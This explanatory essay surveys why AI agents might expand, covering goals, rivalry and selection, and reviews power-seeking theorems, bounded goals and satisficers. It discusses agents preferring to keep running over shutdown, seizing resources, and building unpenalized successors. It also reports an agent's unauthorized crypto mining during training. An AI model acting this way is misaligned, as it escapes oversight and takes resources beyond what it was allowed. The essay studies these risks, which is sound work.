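# Whether expansion comes from an agent's goals or from competition with rivals

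## Three causes of expansion and how to tell them apart

Expansion is sustained growth in the resources, copies, territory or influence that an agent controls, whatever the cause. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, company, state, animal or computer program. Companies expand by opening branches, states by annexing land, and bacteria by dividing. Expansion has drawn attention in artificial intelligence (AI) research because a program that kept gathering money, computers and copies of itself could become very hard to stop. Researchers disagree about why a program would do this. Some attribute it to the program's goals. Others attribute it to competition between programs or between the companies that run them, and they expect agents with rivals to expand even if their own goals require little.

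Suppose an AI system kept acquiring computing power for years, and an observer could see only the number of processors it controlled, which rose every month. At least one real AI agent has briefly attempted something similar. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that ROME, an agent built by an Alibaba-backed team, tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training although nobody had instructed it to.

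The system might be adding processors because its goal calls for more. If it is trying to prove theorems, for example, more processors let it prove more. Or it might have enough for its goal but expand because its rivals are growing too and could one day push it off its own machines. Competition could also explain the expansion without either motive. Perhaps many systems once existed, and this one remains because competition removed those that did not take every processor they could get. The monthly count of processors would look the same in all three cases.

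### Goals, rivals and selection

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Agents nearly always want processors as a means. Final goals can be almost anything. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines one AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants only to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. The sand counter's goal is bounded, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fully satisfy it, while the pi calculator's is open-ended, meaning that more resources always serve it better. Whether the sand counter would stop growing at some point is contentious, though it seems natural to expect that it would.

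Goal-driven expansion is growth that an agent would pursue for its final goal even if it had no rivals. Defensive expansion is growth by an agent that wants only to protect what it has from rivals. Defense also serves a goal, since an agent guarding ten servers wants to keep them, but that agent would have no reason to grow if its rivals disappeared. Buying extra servers as insurance against earthquakes therefore counts as goal-driven, because earthquakes would be a threat even without rivals.

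Selection changes the make-up of a population when some types survive, grow or are copied more than others. It doesn't require any agent to want or fear anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Natural Selection* describes the biological case, in which a trait that helps reproduction starts in one or a few members of a population and spreads through the rest. For AI systems, copying might mean that a company launches a thousand more instances of a program that earns money, and death might mean that the company switches off a program that doesn't.

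The amount of rivalry depends on how power is distributed. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its supremacy. In a multipolar world, several agents hold significant power and none can control the rest.

### The three tests

The explanations predict the same growth in the world as it is, so telling them apart requires changing something, in thought or in a simulation, and working out what each explanation would then predict. Three changes are the most useful for this.

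| Test | What changes | Goal-driven expansion | Defensive expansion | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rivals | The agent is alone and knows it | Continues | Stops | Stops, but survivors keep their dispositions |
| Freeze the population | Rivals stay; copying, death and replacement cease | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Swap the goals | Competition stays; the agents get different final goals | Changes with the goals | Outcome unchanged | Outcome unchanged in the end |

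Removing an agent's rivals is the cleanest way to tell whether it expands because of its goals or out of fear. The agent has to know that the rivals are gone, because a defensive agent responds to rivals it expects as well as those it can see. An agent with an open-ended goal might then expand faster rather than just continue, because rivals sometimes hold expansion back. Bostrom points out that an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken all the resources within reach.

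Removing rivals does not undo the effects of past competition. If years of competition eliminated systems that left processors idle, the survivor will still have whatever dispositions helped it survive after its last competitor shuts down. If it then keeps growing, the growth no longer depends on rivals, even though past competition helped cause it.

The freeze separates the effects of fear from those of selection. Rivals remain as threatening as before, but no agent can multiply, disappear or be replaced by a successor. A defensive agent therefore keeps arming itself, while the mix of types in the population stays fixed, so selection can no longer make expansionist agents more common.

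Two details complicate this test. If the agents learn that none of them can die, a defensive agent loses much of its reason to grow, so either the freeze has to be secret or the agents must still have something else to lose, such as territory or customers. Whoever runs the test must also count agents rather than processors, because an agent that triples its servers makes up a larger share of the world's computing even when the number of agents is fixed, and by that measure selection would still be going on.

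The idea behind the goal swap comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about companies that adopt AI software to do the work of managers. Companies that automate slowly fall behind. The automated ones increasingly trade with each other, governments lose track of them, and their production eventually uses up resources that people need to live. Critch then rewrites the story so that software replaces engineers before managers, and again so that banks automate and keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same both times. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out the steps.

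These stories illustrate a test but don't supply a result, because their author chose the endings. They also vary who does what and when, which is not quite the same as varying what the agents want. The next step is to swap the agents' goals. If a population of theorem provers and a population of sand counters both end up fighting over every processor, their goals do not explain the fight.

Defensive agents would produce this result quickly, since each can see the threat and respond to it. Selection would take longer, because newly modest agents might leave processors idle until the few agents that used all of theirs displaced them. If every agent left processors idle, nothing would change until some appeared that did not.

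Expansion that continues after agents' goals are changed may still come from their goals. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources and survival. If that is true, replacing an agent that makes paperclips with one that calculates pi could leave the demand for processors unchanged, even without competitors. An unchanged outcome points to competition only if agents with the new goals would not have expanded without rivals.

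The result also depends on which outcome one measures. Competition might force every company to produce and reinvest at the same high rate but leave its owners free to spend the eventual proceeds however they like. The swap would then have no effect on growth but a large effect on what the growth was for.

All three tests can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch 2012) gives the example of a traveler stuck in London because there are leaves on the railway line and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing either obstacle alone would leave the traveler stuck, so neither seems to make any difference, which is absurd.

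An AI system with an open-ended goal and hostile neighbors is in the same position. It would expand to pursue its goal even without the neighbors, and to protect itself from them even if its goal were bounded. Birch prefers a procedure from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which starts with the most plausible story in which the outcome did not happen and then identifies what had to be different. In the most plausible story where the system stops at ten servers, it probably has both a modest goal and peaceful neighbors, so both its goal and its neighbors belong in the explanation.

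### Why one agent expands and why such agents are common

A goal or a fear can explain why a particular system is renting servers, while selection explains why so many of the systems now running are the kind that rent servers.

Biologists have made a similar distinction for decades. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) traces it to Ernst Mayr and Niko Tinbergen and illustrates it with fever. A complete account of fever needs both a proximate and an evolutionary explanation. The proximate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect an infection and raise the body's temperature, and how those mechanisms develop in the individual. The evolutionary explanation describes the history of the capacity for fever and the advantage it gave.

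Mayr's own example was a warbler that set off south from New Hampshire one night in late August. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* (Woodford, 2016) recounts his explanation that the bird left because its ancestors had behaved the same way and had reproduced successfully. The bird did not need any goal, even the goal of reproducing. An AI system might likewise take processors without representing growth as worth having, because people kept and copied systems with that habit. Its goals would then not explain its expansion.

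Philosophers dispute how far selection can explain why an individual has the traits it does. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen 2019) defends the view, which goes back to Elliott Sober, that it cannot. In Witteveen's example, Rose only goes out with blue-eyed people. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but not why her current partner, Thom, has them, since he had them before they met. Similarly, a market that keeps only expansionist systems would explain why they are everywhere, but not how any one of them became expansionist. To explain that, one would have to look at how its developers trained it or what it was copied from.

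Birch thinks this is too strict. Someone could know everything about how a chameleon grows its tongue and claws and still be amazed, on seeing it catch its first insect, at how well it fits its surroundings. Learning about past selection seems to be exactly what would remove that amazement. Witteveen replies that critics on this side misunderstand what it means to explain why an individual has one trait rather than another.

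The outcome of this debate matters little for explaining expansion. Both sides accept that selection can explain why a trait is common. Even if Birch is right, the system could still be expanding now out of a desire for growth, a fear of rivals or mere habit, and each of these would respond differently to a change in circumstances.

### How the causes combine

Selection can produce expansionist goals. If the systems that survive a long competition are those that want more of everything, their goals drive their expansion from then on. Something close to this happens in Critch's story, where the automated companies' real objectives are whatever they acquired during the early boom, when training rewarded productive business practices.

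Causation can also run the other way. Suppose a system with an open-ended goal joins a dozen systems with bounded goals, none of which are growing. The new system starts buying up processors. Its neighbors had no other reason to expand, but they begin buying too, to avoid losing what they have. Some buy too slowly and do not survive. All three causes are now at work, and a single goal started them. An observer who applied the goal swap only at this point might well find that competition explained all the expansion. That would be true of the current situation but would miss how it began.

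Selection can even affect a particular agent through its surroundings. Witteveen discusses Lewens's scenario, in which a trait develops normally in an individual only if enough of its neighbors have a certain trait, and selection maintains the proportion of neighbors that do. Witteveen classes this as a developmental explanation with selection as one component. The AI parallel would be a peaceful system that starts to arm because selection has filled its surroundings with aggressive systems. Its own growth would be defensive, and selection would explain why its neighbors are aggressive.

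The distinctions remain useful despite such loops. Laland and colleagues have pressed biologists to take feedback between causes more seriously, but in *More on how and why* (2013) they still regard separating mechanism, function and evolutionary history as vital where feedback occurs. The loops do, however, make it easy to produce a plausible story. Almost any expansionist agent could have come out of some competition, and the entry *Natural Selection* warns that showing that something can be explained is different from explaining it. Attributing the growth of a particular population to selection requires evidence that the population once varied and that the agents that did not expand did worse for that reason.

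The causes also call for different remedies. Critch compares the agent-focused and process-focused views to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. His remedy under the first view is to give all the agents strong preferences against pushing humanity aside, and under the second it is to reduce the competitive pressure to produce. A believable promise from rivals to leave the agent alone would also reduce defensive expansion, but not expansion driven by goals or selection.

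## Why an agent without rivals might expand

An agent that knows it has no rivals may still have a use for more processors, energy or land. The argument that it would acquire them needs three premises: the agent plans ahead toward a final goal, more resources would make it more likely to reach that goal or let it get further, and gathering them uses up less than it yields. If all three are true, the agent should expand. The thesis of instrumental convergence depends on their being true for a very wide range of final goals.

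In a 2008 conference talk, which he later posted as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used the example of a chess robot to argue that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to similar tendencies, some of them disturbing. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a longer treatment on his site, explains why the robot would seek more resources. It needs computing resources to run, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it would develop subgoals of acquiring both. It might also copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing one would matter less. The robot would have these reasons to expand even if nobody else wanted the same resources.

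Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they appear unless designers counteract them. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because people can have reasons to do something without having a drive to do it, as nearly everyone does with filing a tax return.

Bostrom's 2012 paper argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have reason to gather more resources than it needs to run, even with no rivals or society to impress. People also gather far more than they need, but much of the excess goes toward status, mates and influence. Bostrom gives two reasons that don't depend on such social motives. First, mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and simulated civilizations, so an agent would rarely run out of uses for them. Second, acquiring them would become much easier. Once an agent can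 build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, a single launch is enough to acquire much of the reachable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the resources of distant stars to compute better ways of running the planet and to guard it.

Some of that guarding could be defensive expansion, since the agent might fear a civilization it had not yet met. Bostrom concedes that strategic considerations make the analysis more complicated when an agent is unsure whether it has peers.

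### Counting goals

The phrase "a very wide range of final goals" is vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the idea precise enough to prove theorems about it. The paper uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the branch of AI that trains programs by rewarding them. The model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action in a given state leads to each other state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total of these discounted rewards. The model has only one decision-maker and treats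 everything else as part of the environment, so it suits an agent without rivals.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they draw reward functions from some probability distribution, work out how well an optimal agent starting in that state would do under each, and take the average:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

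V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state *s*. R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose an AI can either switch itself off for good or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle permanently into calculating pi or into counting sand. Each of the three end states has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Switching off gives the AI an average reward of 1/2. Staying on lets it choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3, so it has more power if it keeps running.

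These numbers depend on the distribution. If the AI's designers were known to reward only being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by taking a reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be shuffled in six ways. A patient agent, which cares only about where it ends up, would choose as follows.

| Reward for off | Reward for pi | Reward for sand | Best choice |
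|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep running |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep running |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep running |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep running |

Keeping running is best in four of the six shufflings, and switching off is best in two. Whenever switching off is best, exchanging the rewards for off and pi makes keeping running best, so each shuffling that favors switching off has a matching one that favors keeping running. The two extra shufflings are those that give sand the highest reward. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that for any starting reward function, at least as many of its shufflings favor the branch with more options as favor the other branch. If keeping running led to 999 end states with different rewards, switching off would be best in only one shuffling in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the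 video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. Dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other end states, so most reward functions favor staying alive.

The theorem covers survival and keeping options open, but not gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient, optimal agents would tend to gather resources too. They caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole environment. Defining power by what an optimal agent could achieve is also odd, because such an agent knows how to do everything that can be done. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win.

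They also show that reaching the more powerful position sometimes requires a detour. In one of their environments, one road leads to a place from which the agent can reach all three end states, and another leads straight to two of them. The first road offers more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But for a randomly chosen goal, the second road is better with probability 2/3, because an agent that prefers one of those two end states has no reason to make the detour.

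*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that deals with resources directly. The agent moves resources among the regions of a universe and adds up the utility it gets from each. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. If the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch and could use the surplus elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources there. If the agent cares about the region, every optimal plan still does so when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose there.

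In the model's simplest example, each region is a row of bits. Destroying a 1 yields a unit of energy, and a unit of energy turns a 0 into a 1. Suppose an agent values each 1 at home at 1 and each 1 next door at 0.3. It gains 0.7 each time it destroys a 1 next door to repair a 0 at home, so it continues until its neighbor's region has no 1s left or its own has no 0s. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people who care little about coffee beans grind them up every morning. The example is still a clear case of goal-driven expansion, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumption that taking resources uses up less than it yields.

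### Costs, random goals and real agents

A resource can be useful but not worth the effort of getting it. The philosopher Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the delivery.

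Some defenders of instrumental convergence reply that costs fall as intelligence rises. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. This seems right. Bostrom's probes, for example, use little metal and fuel, but sending them would still be costly to an agent that wants the sky left alone. The objection is much weaker against an agent whose goal uses up resources, because its costs and gains can then largely both be measured in resources.

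Gallow also asks what a superintelligence would choose if its desires were random. He gives each possible world a random score for how much the agent desires it. The scores are independent, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, it can be biased toward those that leave less to chance, but nothing in the model favors acts that gather resources. In one example with three acts, the agent picks them about 38, 33 and 29 percent of the time.

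One-off choices are a poor test of whether an agent would seek resources, though, because the reason to want resources is their later use. When Gallow turns to choices made in several stages, he does find a bias toward acts that leave more choices open later. He denies that this is a bias toward resources or power, although he accepts that they may overlap in particular decisions. He also notes that having more options takes more deliberation and can provoke resentment. A lone agent would face only the first of these drawbacks.

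Gallow and Turner's group reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes in different levels of detail. In the switching-off example, calculating pi counts as one state, however the AI reached it. Gallow lets the agent care about how it reaches a state, so an AI calculating pi might prefer not to pause to seize more matter. This is more realistic, but it makes general predictions hard to make, because for any given act, some possible set of desires would make it the best one.

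Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using counts of states to predict what agents prefer. Suppose engineers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the example above, if "off" is split into three states, with the indicator light red, green or blue, being off comes out best in three of five shufflings. If agents would enter Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If they wouldn't, because all those states would seem much the same to them, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents prefer, which would undermine the original result too.

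Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her is not likely to rob her just because most rearrangements of their values would favor it. What matters is which goals training produces. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It declined to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. One conversation with a chatbot is weak evidence about how a powerful agent would behave, but the general point holds, because developers do not choose goals at random.

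Most of this criticism disputes a stronger claim than that an agent would expand. Thorstad separates three claims: that certain things would help with most goals, that many agents would pursue those things, and that agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He mainly disputes the third. He argues that agents have several goals at once, and that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, although the money would be useful to him. But scruples seem to limit where an agent gets its resources more than whether it wants them. People who wouldn't rob a bank still save for retirement, and a well-meaning AI that wanted to cure every disease would want laboratories and processors.

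The same is true of Thorstad's reply to the model with regions. He points out that designers could give the human region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it from elsewhere. That would be much better for humans, but the agent would still be expanding.

### When one option gives more power than another

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) rebuilds the argument without rewards that accumulate over time. The agent moves through a decision tree, where it chooses the branch at some points and chance determines the branch at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power at a given position if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries from there.

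The agent maximizes expected utility, meaning it gives every outcome a number and chooses the lottery with the highest average. To represent ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws the numbers at random and assumes very little about how. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high number, no pattern of numbers is ruled out in advance, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Such an agent's choice depends on what "larger" means.

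| Option A gives more power than option B if A's lotteries... | A random agent is... |
|---|---|
| include all of B's and some others | more likely to choose A |
| surround all of B's, with room to spare in every direction | certain to choose A |
| include all of B's and some others, after relabeling the outcomes | at least as likely to choose A |
| surround all of B's, after relabeling the outcomes | more likely to choose A |

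Survival usually meets at least the condition in the first row, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without it. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may meet the condition in the second row. Suppose the agent's best lottery under option B gives a 60 percent chance of its favorite outcome, 30 percent of its second choice and 10 percent of its least favorite. If option A's lotteries surround B's, the agent can choose one that moves a little probability from the worst outcome to the best, perhaps giving 61, 30 and 9 percent. Any agent with preferences would want that lottery and would accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it. Tarsney admits that treating resources this way takes "quite a bit of idealization". These conditions rarely hold exactly, because most real choices close off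 some possibilities while opening others.

No ranking of options could cover every case. Suppose an agent facing ten possible outcomes can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/9. The boost raises one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome but one will take the veto, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the boost would leave a 1/12 chance of the one it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the boost, because 1/4 is better than 1/9. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about agents' goals, namely whether they tend to be easy or hard to satisfy.

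The uncertainty shrinks for an agent that could gain control of nearly everything. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that has it can get whatever it wants most. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects it to tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to try for it. In a multipolar world like the present one, even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to it, and pursuing power usually brings great risks and rules out a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in such a world.

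The argument from goals is most informative where competition is weakest. An agent with a good chance of becoming a singleton has strong reason to seek power, almost regardless of what it wants. If it succeeded and could then bring about any outcome, more power would be useless to it, and further expansion would depend on how many resources its preferred outcome required. A singleton confined to one planet could not bring about every outcome, since it could suppress every challenger and still lack the matter it needed.

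The premise about planning gets less attention in this dispute, but it may be weaker for a lone agent than for others. One argument for treating capable AIs as expected utility maximizers is that agents with inconsistent preferences accept combinations of deals that guarantee a loss, so optimization would eliminate them. Tarsney is skeptical of this argument. Bostrom makes a related point about inconsistent beliefs, which do an agent little harm if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. A lone agent meets no bookmakers, so if it is a consistent maximizer, its training or some past competition probably made it one.

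### A lone agent with an open-ended goal

Many of the doubts about random goals don't apply when the goal is known to be open-ended. The pi calculator can use another processor, which is clear without counting reward functions. Whether it would acquire one still depends on whether it plans far enough ahead and whether the processor is worth the resources needed to get it.

Suppose that building a processor occupies an existing one for a year, and that the new one then works for ten years. The agent gives up one processor-year of digits now for ten later. If it values each year's digits at 90 percent of the previous year's, the later ones are worth about 5.9 processor-years today, so it should build. If it values them at only 40 percent, they are worth about 0.67, so it should use the existing processor to calculate digits instead. A very impatient agent could therefore have an open-ended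 goal and not expand.

A patient agent would not lose its reason to expand over time. Bostrom points out that an agent deciding whether to launch a probe 100 million years from now discounts the cost and the benefit by the same factor. If building is worthwhile this year and the balance of cost and benefit stays as good, it will be worthwhile every year after. The pi calculator would keep building until it ran out of reachable matter, which Bostrom says would happen when the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried everything else too far away.

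An agent without rivals would lose little by spending centuries testing its first probe, because nobody else could reach the next star first. It might also have a reason to hold back, because its own copies could turn against it. In Omohundro's account, as Self-Aware Systems presents it, a copy still wants to preserve itself because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment. Bostrom also allows that a singleton unsure of its own stability might leave some technologies undeveloped. A pi calculator that could not build probes it trusted might stay in one solar system to avoid creating rivals.

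## Whether a bounded goal makes an agent stop

Bostrom's sand counter might keep acquiring resources even after it had finished counting and seemed to need no more, depending on what its designers had bounded. They could limit an agent in at least five ways, and each leaves it some reason to keep growing.

### What each bound limits

| Bound | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on utility | How good any outcome can be for the agent | How much it spends on making the best outcome more certain |
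| Deadline | How long an investment has to pay off | How much it gathers before the deadline |
| Good-enough threshold | The need to look for a better plan | Which acceptable plan it picks |
| Diminishing returns to resources | The appeal of gambling for a large amount | Gains that are safe or free |
| Cost or limit on effort and side effects | The amount it uses or changes | Anything the measure misses |

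A goal can be open-ended even if its utility is capped. Suppose the pi calculator gets a utility of 1 − 1/(n + 1) for calculating n digits. Its utility can never exceed 1, but every digit raises it, so the goal remains open-ended. The sand counter's goal is bounded because its utility reaches the maximum when the count is complete and stays there.

A deadline restrains an agent only if the agent grows slowly. Suppose a processor can spend each day either calculating digits or building a copy of itself, and only digits from the first 30 days count. An agent that starts with one processor can do no better than to build for 28 days, reaching about 268 million processors, and then calculate for two. If each copy took 20 days to build, the agent would lose 20 days of calculation to building the first copy and gain only 10 from it, so it would not build any.

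A penalty on effort addresses expansion more directly. *Laziness in AI*, a forum post, suggests penalizing an agent for the energy its plan requires or the computation it uses in planning, which would favor simple plans that people could follow. Penalizing side effects would extend this to any change the agent makes to the world beyond its task. Both effort and side effects are hard to measure. For example, an agent penalized only for its own electricity use could get another machine to do the work.

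*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyzes agents that have a fixed budget of resources and stop running when it is used up. This constraint can make them more cautious or more reckless, and so put them at odds with the people they work for.

### The price of certainty

The main objection to the idea that a bounded goal makes an agent stop is that the agent can never be quite sure it has succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to paint one particular car red. After painting it, the AI could still use more energy to make extra sure that the car was red and would stay red. If it is never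 certain, they argue, it will prefer to use the universe's resources to raise its confidence in tiny steps.

A small model shows when this is right. The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, so its expected utility equals its chance of success. The chance of failure starts at 0.1, and each extra unit of resources, such as another coat of paint or another camera, halves it.

The first unit cuts the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.05, a gain of 0.05. The sixth cuts it from about 0.0031 to 0.0016, and a seventh would gain the agent only about 0.0008. If acquiring each unit lowers utility by 0.001, the agent stops after six. Without that penalty, it keeps acquiring units because every gain is greater than zero. The cap therefore bounds the agent's behavior only when combined with a penalty, though a small one is enough.

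How small the cost can be depends on how quickly extra resources reduce the chance of failure. Suppose instead that this chance is 0.1/(n + 1) after n units. The first unit still halves it, but each later unit cuts it by a smaller fraction.

| Utility cost of a unit | Units bought if each halves the chance of failure | Units bought if the chance falls more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 6 | 9 |
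| One millionth | 16 | 315 |
| One billionth | 26 | 9,999 |
| One trillionth | 36 | 316,227 |

Making units a billion times cheaper multiplies the agent's purchases by six in the first case and by about 35,000 in the second. The agent stops in both cases, but the second could badly surprise a designer who chose the cost with the first in mind.

There are also doubts that resources cannot reduce. If all the cameras share a flaw, or the agent suspects that it has misunderstood what its designers meant by "red", another camera of the same kind won't reduce its doubt. The objection works only if the agent has a doubt that never quite disappears and that more resources always reduce a little.

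It is less obvious what would count against fetching more units, since an agent that wants only a red car doesn't mind working. Part of the penalty could come from the goal itself. If fetching each unit carries a one in a thousand chance of ruining the car, each unit lowers the agent's chance of having a red car by roughly 0.001, without designers adding anything. But such risks shrink as the agent becomes more skillful. A penalty that designers build in would not shrink in the same way, provided the agent couldn't get around the measure it is based on.

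Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI would probably want many things at once. People stop caring about more oxygen once they have enough, but they can nearly always think of a use for more money or a way they would like to improve the world. A single preference that can never be fully satisfied would keep the AI expanding, even if all its others were satisfied.

The model partly supports this. If the agent has a slight fondness for owning equipment, worth 0.002 a unit, the fondness outweighs the cost of 0.001 and the agent never stops. If the fondness is worth only 0.0005, the agent buys one more unit, the seventh, and then stops. Once an agent has nearly achieved its main goal, even very weak preferences can decide what it does next, and these can favor growth or oppose it. A messy set of goals might include a dislike of clutter or of disturbing people as well as a taste for more. So an unsatisfied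 preference keeps the agent expanding only if it outweighs everything that counts against further growth.

### Settling for good enough

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan it considers good enough instead of looking for the best one. Suppose it accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of a red car. One extra unit achieves that, so the satisficer can stop long before it reaches certainty. But it could also choose to cover a continent with cameras, because the threshold excludes plans that are too unreliable but not plans that are excessive.

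The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer might turn itself into an expected utility maximizer. A maximizer with the same goal would very probably do well enough, so becoming or building one is an acceptable plan, and possibly an easy one. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in "It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness," from *If Anyone Builds It*. They write that a very lazy person sounds safe to be around until that person sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant. Someone who merely did whatever got the job done might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

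One reply is that a satisficer has no reason to prefer this plan to any other acceptable one. If it considers simple plans first and takes the first acceptable one, it will paint the car. Armstrong's worry is more serious for a task like curing a disease, where the agent may see no acceptable plan it could carry out itself and might find it easier to design something smarter.

The successor's goal also matters. A maximizer that inherited both the capped goal and the penalty of 0.001 would stop after six units, like its maker. The danger is greatest when the penalty covers only the agent's own effort, because a lazy agent then has a positive reason to build a successor that isn't penalized.

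Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce a lasting disposition of this kind in a very capable AI. They expect it to be a superficial patch, because planning to push the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than planning to push it a little while making sure nothing else pushes harder. Their prediction is about superintelligence, so experiments on weaker systems can't settle it.

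### Retargetable agents

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more formal reason not to rely on satisficing. The earlier theorem about shuffled rewards covered only optimal agents, but this paper shows that the result doesn't require optimality.

A decision rule may have a setting that someone could change, such as a utility function. The agent using it may face a choice with some outcomes, A, available on one branch and others, B, on the other. The rule is retargetable from A to B if one fixed way of shuffling the setting turns every setting that makes the agent favor A into one that makes it favor B. If n different shufflings do this and never give the same result twice, each setting that makes the agent favor A has its own n counterparts that make it favor B. So among all the shuffled versions of any setting, at least n times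 as many make the agent favor B as make it favor A.

The rule doesn't have to involve wanting anything. One of the paper's examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number makes the agent pick B, so the result applies. It doesn't apply to a rule that always picks A.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has an appendix that applies several decision rules to three outcomes with utilities of 10, 5 and 0. The outcomes could be the off, pi and sand states from the earlier example, with pi and sand available only to an agent that keeps running. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes whose utility passes a threshold of 3. The minimizer always picks the worst outcome.

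| Utility of being off | Maximizer keeps running | Minimizer keeps running | Satisficer keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | Always | Half the time |
| 5 | Always | Always | Half the time |
| 0 | Always | Never | Always |

Each row covers two of the six shufflings, so each of the three agents keeps running two thirds of the time on average. This is because a rule that depends only on utilities picks each of the three outcomes a third of the time over all the shufflings, and two of those outcomes require the agent to stay on.

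The first row shows that lowering an agent's standards can make it less safe. When the designers have made being off the best outcome, the maximizer always switches off, but the satisficer does so only half the time. If there were 999 acceptable outcomes that required it to keep running, it would switch off once in a thousand times. These figures assume that the satisficer chooses at random among acceptable outcomes. One that switched off whenever that was acceptable would do so in both of the first two rows.

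Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it seek anything outside. A better algorithm might stay in the first room for a key when keys are worth more than swords, but go to another room for a sword if the two values were swapped. They speculate that more capable training methods are generally more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

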